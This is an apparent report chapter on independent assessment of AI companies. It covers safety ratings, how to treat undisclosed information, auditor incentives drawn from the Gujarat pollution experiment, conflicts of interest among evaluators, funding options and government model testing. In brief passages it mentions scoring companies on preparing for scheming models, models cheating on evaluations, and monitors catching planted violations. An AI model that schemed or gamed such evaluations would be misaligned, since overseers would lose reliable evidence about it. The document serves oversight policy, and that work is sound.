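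The objection is strongest when an audit is treated as a certificate of safety, and much weaker when the audit is used to check whether a company does what it says, because some routine checks are useful. For example, Anthropic's contractor platforms had a gap in their biological-weapons filters. An auditor with a list of every place where people could use the models, and instructions to confirm that the filters were on in each, could have found the gap in an afternoon. The list would have had to come from network or billing records, rather than from the team that had forgotten the platforms.

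A check like that requires neither a mature standard nor an auditor's opinion. Accountants have long sold agreed-upon procedures to clients who want particular facts confirmed, and the format suits a field where people don't yet agree on what "adequate" means. The auditor would publish the list of checks and the result of each. Readers could then see how many checks there were and whether they were the right ones, which they couldn't tell from the single word "compliant".

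## Raters who compare companies from public information

Raters grade several companies on the same criteria, using what developers and journalists have published and sometimes a questionnaire. This is evidence analysis without privileged access. Companies can't easily block it because raters, unlike auditors, don't depend on company records that they can see only with consent or under a law that compels access, but raters also can't see information that remains undisclosed.

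### Three ratings

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company against absolute standards in the domains they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

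The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains. The ten indicators on information sharing together therefore count as much as the four on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The table also includes scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where an A is 4.0.

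| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | No |
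| Mistral | F | 0.33 | None | No |

The French non-profit SaferAI rates companies more narrowly, on the safety frameworks they publish. In a SaferAI study published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so individual scores may have changed.

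Unlike the Index, SaferAI fixes its weights in advance. In the July 2025 version, covering the well-known risks was worth 5% of the total, as half of a category worth 40% of a dimension worth 25% (the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces the weights). Having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources was worth about 0.85%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025). A reader who thinks such an officer matters more than covering the well-known risks can recalculate the total with different weights.

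Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch alone and launched it in April 2024. He rewrote it from scratch in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September. It compared seven companies on criteria weighted by how important they were for safety and how informative they were. In the final version, Anthropic scored 70% for safety research and 44% for assessing its models' risks, the highest scores in both categories. No company scored above 8% on preparing for models that scheme. Stein-Perlman wrote that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls, and that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

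Readers can check SaferAI's reasoning most closely. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, Stelling and colleagues give a score, quotations from the company's framework, their reasons and a suggested improvement. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the survey answers but keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

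### How to score silence

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places in the Index. One possible explanation is that companies with good practices are happier to describe them. Another is that the experts gave low grades where they had little to read. One indicator records whether a company answered the survey, so a company that ignores the survey can lose marks for not answering as well as for the missing information.

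When information is missing, every rater must either give a bad score or estimate what the truth probably is, as Buck Shlegeris describes.

Suppose a rater scores the security of four companies, A to D, from 0 to 100, and their true scores are 90, 70, 50 and 10. Company B has good security but can't publish the details, because they would help attackers. The others will publish if it raises their score. The rater's best guess for a company that publishes nothing is 55, the average of the four.

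| Company | True score | If silence scores 0 | If silence scores 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90, publishes | 90, publishes |
| B | 70 | 0, cannot publish | 55, cannot publish |
| C | 50 | 50, publishes | 55, stays silent |
| D | 10 | 10, publishes | 55, stays silent |

If a rater scores silence as zero, even D publishes, and readers learn the truth about three of the four companies. But B comes last, below D, whose security is terrible. If the rater scores silence as 55, no company is misjudged as badly as B was, but D gains 45 points by hiding bad news, and readers can't tell B, C and D apart.

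A cleverer rater would notice that companies with good news tend to publish it, and would lower the guess for the silent ones. If the guess fell to about 43, the true average of the three silent companies, C would publish its 50. That would leave B and D, with an average of 40. D would still do better by hiding its low score, because the rater can't distinguish it from B, which has a good reason for secrecy. If B could publish too, the guess would keep falling until D had nothing to gain from staying silent.

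AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and Shlegeris reports that some people at Google DeepMind then found the scorecard less credible. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), a commenter argued that Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting its assets. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but said it was hard to capture the quality of security with objective criteria based on public information.

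So the rater published a score that he suspected was misleading. This was defensible because it pressed Google for disclosure, and because an exception could only have rested on Google's reputation. But the score was little help to readers who wanted to know whose models were easiest to steal. It also gave Google's staff, who could see the mistake, a reason to dismiss the other scores. Shlegeris points out that developers can use such mistakes to discredit a rater among their own employees.

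The Future of Life Institute avoids part of the problem by not grading how well companies protect their model weights, since they rarely disclose it. That prevents a false score but leaves one of the main dangers out of the comparison. In other areas, the institute lets each expert decide how to interpret missing information, and the experts disagree. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate and others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers, though all three companies still got an F.

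SaferAI has an easier task because it rates what a company's framework says. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that a score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention a practice. That score is accurate even if the company follows the practice without saying so, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a score for what the company does.

Raters could reduce the damage by publishing both a score for what a company has documented and the range of scores they consider plausible. Company B would then have a documented score of 0 and a wide range, so readers could see that the problem is missing evidence. B would still have a reason to disclose whatever it safely could, perhaps by letting an outsider inspect its security and publish a conclusion.

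### Risk today or readiness for later

Raters also have to decide whether to grade how well a company handles its present risks, how well it is preparing for more dangerous models, or both. Shlegeris classifies SaferAI's ratings as being about preparedness and the other two as covering both.

A grade for present risk needs fewer assumptions, but it may stay reassuring until shortly before the danger becomes severe. In the Index, Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms, helped by safety benchmark results that one expert found stronger than expected. It got an F for existential safety because the experts saw little sign that it had engaged with the subject. An overall grade averages the two, so it doesn't suit someone choosing a chatbot for a shop, who might reasonably care more about current harms, or a government planning for much more capable models, which would care more about existential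 safety.

Grades for preparedness depend on contested views about what will work. One expert on the institute's panel argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. Another objected to relying mainly on alignment, since some of the worst harms so far, such as chatbots encouraging delusions, may come from overly agreeable models. A researcher who disagrees with these arguments has reason to discount the D+ that Anthropic and OpenAI received for existential safety, the highest grade in that domain.

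The standard behind a score matters as much as its date. AI Lab Watch's final version scored companies on whether they were preparing to protect their models and code even from top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions. Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3% and every other company zero. Google therefore ranked first in the category where its low score had caused the dispute, but a customer can learn almost nothing from the 5% about whether an ordinary criminal could break in today.

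### Why comparison cuts both ways

All three raters make companies easy to compare. METR deliberately made comparison hard in its Frontier Risk Report because it needed the companies' private information.

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons to expect comparison to improve companies' behaviour. If one company publishes detailed thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its rivals can't easily claim that doing so is impractical. Companies also care about their reputation with regulators and with the researchers they want to hire. In SaferAI's ratings, a company that adopted all the best practices already in use would score 75% on risk governance, where the median company scored 20%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. On risk analysis the same approach would score only 28%, so copying would not be enough.

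The pressure has not been enough to hold companies to their most demanding promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the July panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. The Index may have encouraged Meta to write the framework, but new laws in Europe and the United States gave it a reason to do so anyway.

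Comparison also exposes companies to more criticism when they are candid. In the 2026 survey, only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal use of the model. It disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for a period. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before such use begins. The recommendation was sensible, and OpenAI still did well in that domain, but companies that hadn't answered the question avoided the same criticism. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey since the first edition, didn't answer this one. It gave no public reason in the Index, so its silence can't be attributed to the ranking.

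Shlegeris concludes that whether to compare companies depends on the goal. Comparison makes sense for a rater who wants to put pressure on companies, but an assessor who wants to use companies' secrets to inform others about the overall risk will probably learn more by promising not to rank them. Separate organisations can do these two kinds of work, but one organisation would find it hard to do both, because a company it had just publicly ranked last would be reluctant to share secrets with it.

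### What a grade supports

A high grade is good evidence that a company has published more, promised more or tested more visibly than its rivals, but much weaker evidence about the safety of any particular model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The grades also don't rank companies by how dangerous they are. When the institute chose companies for the July edition, DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, while Anthropic had built one that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. DeepSeek could have far worse safety practices and still pose less risk in some areas because its models could do less.

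Small differences in score mean very little. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between editions, which turned a C+ into a C on the scorecard (it is still listed as a C+ in one line of the July report). If all seven experts had graded every domain, OpenAI would have received 42 grades, and lowering about four of them by one step, such as from B to B-, would account for the whole fall. Not every expert graded every domain, so even fewer changes could have been enough. The institute also added two indicators between the editions, on safety incidents and military use, so the scores don't measure exactly the same thing.

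SaferAI's scores for individual criteria can move much further. In July 2025, it gave xAI 57% and Anthropic 7% for setting a risk tolerance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). In the December study, every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Either xAI's framework had changed or SaferAI had judged it differently, and a reader would need the quotations behind both scores to know which.

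Raters' biggest errors are likely to come from facts they could not have known. Anthropic ranked first in July, a month before it disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters, so the institute's experts could not have marked it down for the gap. They have to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which the institute calls a significant limitation.

Rated companies have mostly answered in general terms. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a Google DeepMind spokesperson told reporters after the December 2025 edition that the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". The American Bazaar quotes OpenAI as saying that it shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards. None of the three companies disputed a particular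 grade in these replies.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website had so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. Another reader asked what a score of 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered.

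## Whether independence changes what assessors report

Unlike raters, most assessors need something from the company they assess, such as a fee or an invitation to assess it again. The best evidence on whether this changes their reports comes from audits of polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Most of these plants are textile factories. Each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. On paper the rules are strict. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

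*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the experiment, despite the rules, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

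The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, 233 of them, chosen at random, followed new rules, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
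3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most.

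In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they still found that firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, which gave them less reason to please the plant. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from bringing in more honest auditors, which is a reason not to trust an AI assessor mainly because its staff seem honest.

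### What Gujarat can't tell us about AI

The experiment made all four changes together, including the change in who paid, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It therefore doesn't show that AI companies should stop paying their assessors.

A pollution reading also has a right answer, which a second team can check with the same equipment, but many findings about AI don't have one. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depended on how it scored cheating, though none of them was dishonest. A repeat check would catch an AI evaluator who invented results, but it would not show which scoring method was best.

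The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator, which could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, and which kept the harshest penalties for the worst polluters. More honest reports about an AI company may change little if nobody with power over the company acts on them. Gujarat also had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, and more volunteered than the experiment could use, while frontier AI has only a handful of qualified assessors.

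Finally, the Gujarat auditors were fabricating results before the reform, and nobody has shown anything like that among AI assessors. If bias in AI assessment consists of softer wording and omitted objections, a reform would have less to fix, and its effect would be harder to detect.

### Credit ratings and Enron

Credit rating agencies are a closer match in that respect, because a rating is a judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake, which would make sense if the hope of fees made it generous. This wasn't an experiment, so something else about those companies might explain the pattern. But Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin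 and Tang that suggests business interests affect ratings. Inside a single agency, an internal surveillance team judged certain complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

People who argue for independent AI assessment more often cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from the company in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. The paper concludes that "financial dependence undermines oversight".

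One case can't support a rule that general. It shows that a large, well-known audit firm can fail this badly while selling other services to its client, but Andersen might have missed or allowed the fraud even without the consulting money. We also can't infer from this case how often such failures happen, because auditors who had the same conflict and did honest work don't become well known.

The reforms that followed Enron dealt with only part of the problem. Congress set up the oversight board for auditors and restricted the other services they may sell to the companies they audit. It didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted it to. Companies still chose and paid their own auditors, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed auditors'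 incentives.

### Five ways to depend on a developer

Fees are the most obvious way for an assessor to depend on a developer. A small assessor that gets most of its income from one developer can't easily afford to lose those contracts. An assessor can also depend on a developer for other work, as Andersen depended on Enron for business beyond the audit. Equity can matter even when the developer pays the assessor nothing. Many assessors used to work at AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually can't sell their shares for some time.

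The prospect of a job at an AI company can influence individual assessors, even if their organisation has no financial conflicts of interest. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes AI companies hiring the outside experts best placed to criticise them. According to Hashim, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. The companies also offer a close view of the technology, which may tempt researchers more than the money.

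Fifth, assessors depend on developers for future access. A developer can punish an assessor by inviting someone else next time, without having to sue or cancel a payment.

| Role | Fees | Other business | Equity | Future jobs | Being let in again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Varies; some refuse them | Low for small specialists | Possible among former employees | High | High for unreleased models, none for downloadable ones |
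| Embedded evaluator | Varies | High for consultancies | Possible among former employees | Highest, since they work beside the people who hire | Highest |
| Evidence analyst | Varies | Low for small specialists | Possible among former employees | High | High if the work needs private answers |
| Auditor | High where the developer hires the auditor | High for large accounting and consulting firms | Low if strict rules apply | Moderate | Low where the law guarantees access, but the developer can hire a different auditor |
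| Rater | Low | Low | Possible through donors | Moderate | None |

Raters don't face the pressure to keep their access to a company, but embedded evaluators can't work without it. Unfortunately, this gives the assessors who can learn the most the strongest reason to avoid annoying the company.

Under the Illinois law, the developer retains the auditor and can look for a lenient one, as audited firms could under the old system in Gujarat. A draft federal bill from June 2026 went further in other respects. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the government would license auditors, who would judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate as well as whether it followed its own rules. But each developer would still retain its auditor, as in Gujarat, where auditors were also certified.

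### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

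Accenture and Anthropic already had close business ties. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc (2026) says in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture makes money by helping other businesses use Claude, and this may be a bigger problem than the evaluation fee. Accenture is a huge firm that could survive losing the evaluation contract, though Andersen was also a huge firm with many clients. But if Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, it would be warning off its parent company's customers. Product certifiers would hesitate to call this a third-party assessment, because Accenture is a major user of Claude and earns money as its use spreads.

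The choice has some merit. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, and it has far more staff than any non-profit evaluator, in a field with a severe shortage of people. Its findings could be very useful to Anthropic's engineers, but they would be much less useful to outsiders deciding whether to trust Anthropic, unless Accenture publishes enough evidence for others to check.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes it. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that Anthropic proposed this in a policy framework in June, and that either company can also work with others. A company gains little by pointing out a flaw in its own arrangement, so Anthropic's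 admission is worth taking seriously. However, pooled funding would not address the joint business group.

### Assessors who refuse payment

METR and Transluce refused payment for the Hugging Face investigation and the autumn pilot, which removed OpenAI's most direct way to reward a favorable report. Both still accepted free computing, which is a weaker temptation than cash because an assessor can't pay salaries with it. But an assessor that has planned a year's research around free computing would find it hard to lose.

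Refusing money doesn't give an assessor control over the text either. METR also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without pay. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final wording. METR has acknowledged that its wish to keep good relations with developers affected parts of its Frontier Risk Report. It wrote that report without a fee, so the pressure most likely came from its need for access.

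An assessor that refuses fees needs other funding. METR, which raised $71 million in six months, says it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives. As reported, this policy doesn't exclude investors in AI companies, and critics have focused on them. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that some of METR's funding traces back to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. Bass says the money passes through the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

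Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz replied that his family's Anthropic shares are all in a foundation and bring no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving said the organisation had not received the shares.

Even if Bass is right about where the money comes from, it is unclear how much the source matters. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If a damning report from METR cut Anthropic's value by 1%, the stake would lose up to $77 million, slightly more than METR raised in those six months. A donor in this position could therefore have a financial interest in what METR says. But that interest would affect a report only if the donor pressured METR or METR feared that it might, and Protos reports no evidence of either. METR has also continued to criticise Anthropic, most recently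 in its November review of the company's risk report.

The worry is harder to dismiss for assessors as a group, who may be better funded when the companies they assess do well on the stock market. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies listing their shares.

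Independence from developers doesn't make an assessor neutral, because donors can push it toward overstating risk. People who fund research on AI catastrophe tend to think that catastrophe is fairly likely, and an assessor might hesitate to tell them that a danger they pay it to study is small.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Two of these conditions are that the developer does not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest, including any stake the developer or a competitor holds in the evaluator. METR used the standard for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce and SecureBio have also adopted it.

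AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its reward depend on what it finds. It says developers should host several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree. It also calls for protecting evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and giving them funding they can count on even after an unflattering report.

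The letter came out on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, which seems to fail the condition on other business. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among those who signed, in a personal capacity. They have an interest here too, because a rule against other business keeps out large consultancies and leaves more work to specialists like them. The rule is still a good one, for the reason Andersen illustrates.

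AEF-1 itself has gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that it runs to about 19 pages and cites almost nothing from the long history of such rules in medicine and other sciences. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or are considering an offer. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

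Bak-Coleman reports that one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn 2026 assessment of the company, and that METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, and METR had disclosed the talks itself, in documents Bak-Coleman links to. Bak-Coleman also reports that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist doesn't mention the researcher's previous job.

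AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. Panel members with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can take part, but they can't vote on the affected recommendations.

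Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". The examples show that the checklist missed conflicts of interest, but not that anyone softened a finding. Those gaps are still worth fixing, and adding a question about recent and prospective jobs would take almost no effort.

Disclosing a conflict of interest gives readers a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't reduce the assessor's incentive to please the developer. In Gujarat, everybody knew that the plants paid the auditors, and the audits were still unreliable. A rule that removed people from an assessment once they began job talks with the developer would be more effective.

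### Who else could pay

CNBC notes that the White House accord of September 2026 did not settle who would pay outside assessors. There are at least four alternatives to having the developer pay.

Koivula and Tlaie favour a pooled fund, to which each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would choose the assessors and pay them. On Koivula and Tlaie's 2025 figures, the fund would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies. An assessor's income would then not depend on any one company. But contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessments could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie also want the developers' Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which would give its members an early say in who counts as qualified.

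A compulsory levy would solve the problem of companies leaving. It could use the same formula, and the money it raised would grow with the industry. But it would need a law, which the companies that have to pay can fight. Gujarat's industry went to court to remove the audit requirement and lost.

Insurers have a stronger motive than almost anyone to assess risk accurately, since they lose money if they underestimate it. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs responded to a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection bodies, which now certify cars and medical devices. Under a similar scheme for AI, insurers would charge less to developers that pass a credible assessment. But unlike a boiler explosion, a failure in a widely used model could hit every policyholder at once,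 and insurers have little past data for setting prices. They also care only about harm that somebody would have to pay for, so the scheme depends on strong liability laws. Even then, an insurer has little reason to study a catastrophe far larger than the most it could pay out.

Governments can pay assessors out of taxes and give them a legal right of entry. The UK's AI Security Institute is already publicly funded, and the June draft bill would have given its American counterpart $100 million a year. But governments have their own interests in AI companies. Transformer reported that month that senior Trump administration officials had discussed taking equity stakes in the largest ones. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have much the same conflict of interest as any other shareholder.

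The levy and the government budget look better than the other two for the most dangerous risks, because a developer can't withdraw from them. A pooled fund could start much sooner and would still improve on direct payment. But changing who pays is unlikely to be enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform supported one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could have cancelled the effect of the higher fee with a bribe, and auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency if they had not been randomly assigned.

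Random assignment would be difficult with so few AI assessors, but a fund or a regulator, rather than the developer, could at least choose the assessor and pay a second one to repeat part of the work. The developer would also have to give the assessors access. A developer that refused an assessor sent by a voluntary fund would risk little more than bad publicity, whereas a plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity.

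## What governments, boards and the public learn from each role

Assessors have to leave some evidence out of their public reports to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers, even when the developer neither pays nor chooses them. Only a few people read the full evidence, so how much a government, a board or a member of the public learns depends a good deal on whether they can read all of it or only the public report.

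### Conclusions that rest on undisclosed facts

Buck Shlegeris describes two ways an assessor can inform people when some of the evidence is secret. The assessor can study the company's private information and pass on only a conclusion, or it can reason only from facts that the reader already knows or has clearance to know. Shlegeris calls the first approach "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult and expects to replace the term.

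His test is whether the conclusion relies on facts missing from the report. Suppose an assessor writes that a company's monitor caught 95 of 100 planted violations. Readers can't check the number, but they can decide whether 95 is good enough, so they only have to believe the assessor isn't lying. If the assessor instead writes only that the monitoring looks fine, based on private facts, readers also have to trust the assessor's idea of "fine".

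The secrets can belong to the company or to the assessor. In Shlegeris's table of existing projects, only assessors who generate facts keep secrets of their own, such as confidential test questions. If evidence analysts withhold anything, it is the company's secrets. He counts METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report as relying on company secrets, and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's training accident as relying on none.

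Brundage and colleagues argue for conclusions that readers have to take on trust. Many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and people in other industries already rely on auditors who see what the public can't. An assessor who refuses to use confidential information also has to make assumptions about what is missing. Shlegeris thinks it may be hard to get stakeholders to accept assessments that assume the worst.

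The case against secret assessment is that readers can't tell a careful assessor from a careless one. A reader might think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. If a competent assessor would clear 95% of sound models and 10% of faulty ones, and clears this one, the chance of a fault falls to 2.6%. But if the reader thinks there is a one in five chance that this assessor would clear anything, it falls only to 6.8%, and if they think the chance is one in two, only to about 12%. These figures are invented, but they show why a conclusion from a secret assessment does little for people who distrust the assessor. This makes it especially hard to persuade the readers who most need persuading, because people who distrust AI companies often distrust the assessors those companies let in.

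Assessors can combine the two approaches by publishing every fact that is safe to publish and asking for trust only on the rest. They can also give some readers a fuller version, since a fact that is too dangerous to publish may be safe to share with a company's board or with officials who have security clearance. Those readers can then judge the evidence themselves, while the public has to trust someone else's judgement of it.

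### What governments need

A government that licenses models needs findings about a particular model before its release, and must be able to compare them with a threshold. A government that intervenes in an emergency needs a new fact quickly, with enough evidence to survive a challenge in court. A government that buys a model for its hospitals needs to know how the model behaves there and which changes would make the assessment out of date.

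Evaluators can supply facts for all three decisions. A licensing authority would also want an analyst or auditor to examine the company behind the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public procurement, with especially strong ones for health and defence. Procurement is probably the easiest place to start, since a buyer can often insist on an assessment without a new law.

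Governments can also test AI models themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. By then, five leading American developers had agreed to give it models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and the center had no permanent legal standing.

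Government testers can use classified information. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A government can also act on what it learns in ways a private evaluator cannot. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. That same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

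The public learns much less from state testing than it could. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented an executive order on advanced AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to their models. The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. A non-profit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration, but the administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model would have to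 do to fail. Like an assessor, a government can ask people to trust conclusions based on undisclosed facts, and a government's conclusions can take a product off the market.

Government testers also answer to politicians. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days as head of CAISI before the White House forced him out, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. By November the center had a new name that used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

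Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test AI models but can't always get access to them, because the companies it most needs to test are American. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share the models they launched on 22 September with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Anthropic had already left the institute out of its testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before release, so it still gets some models.

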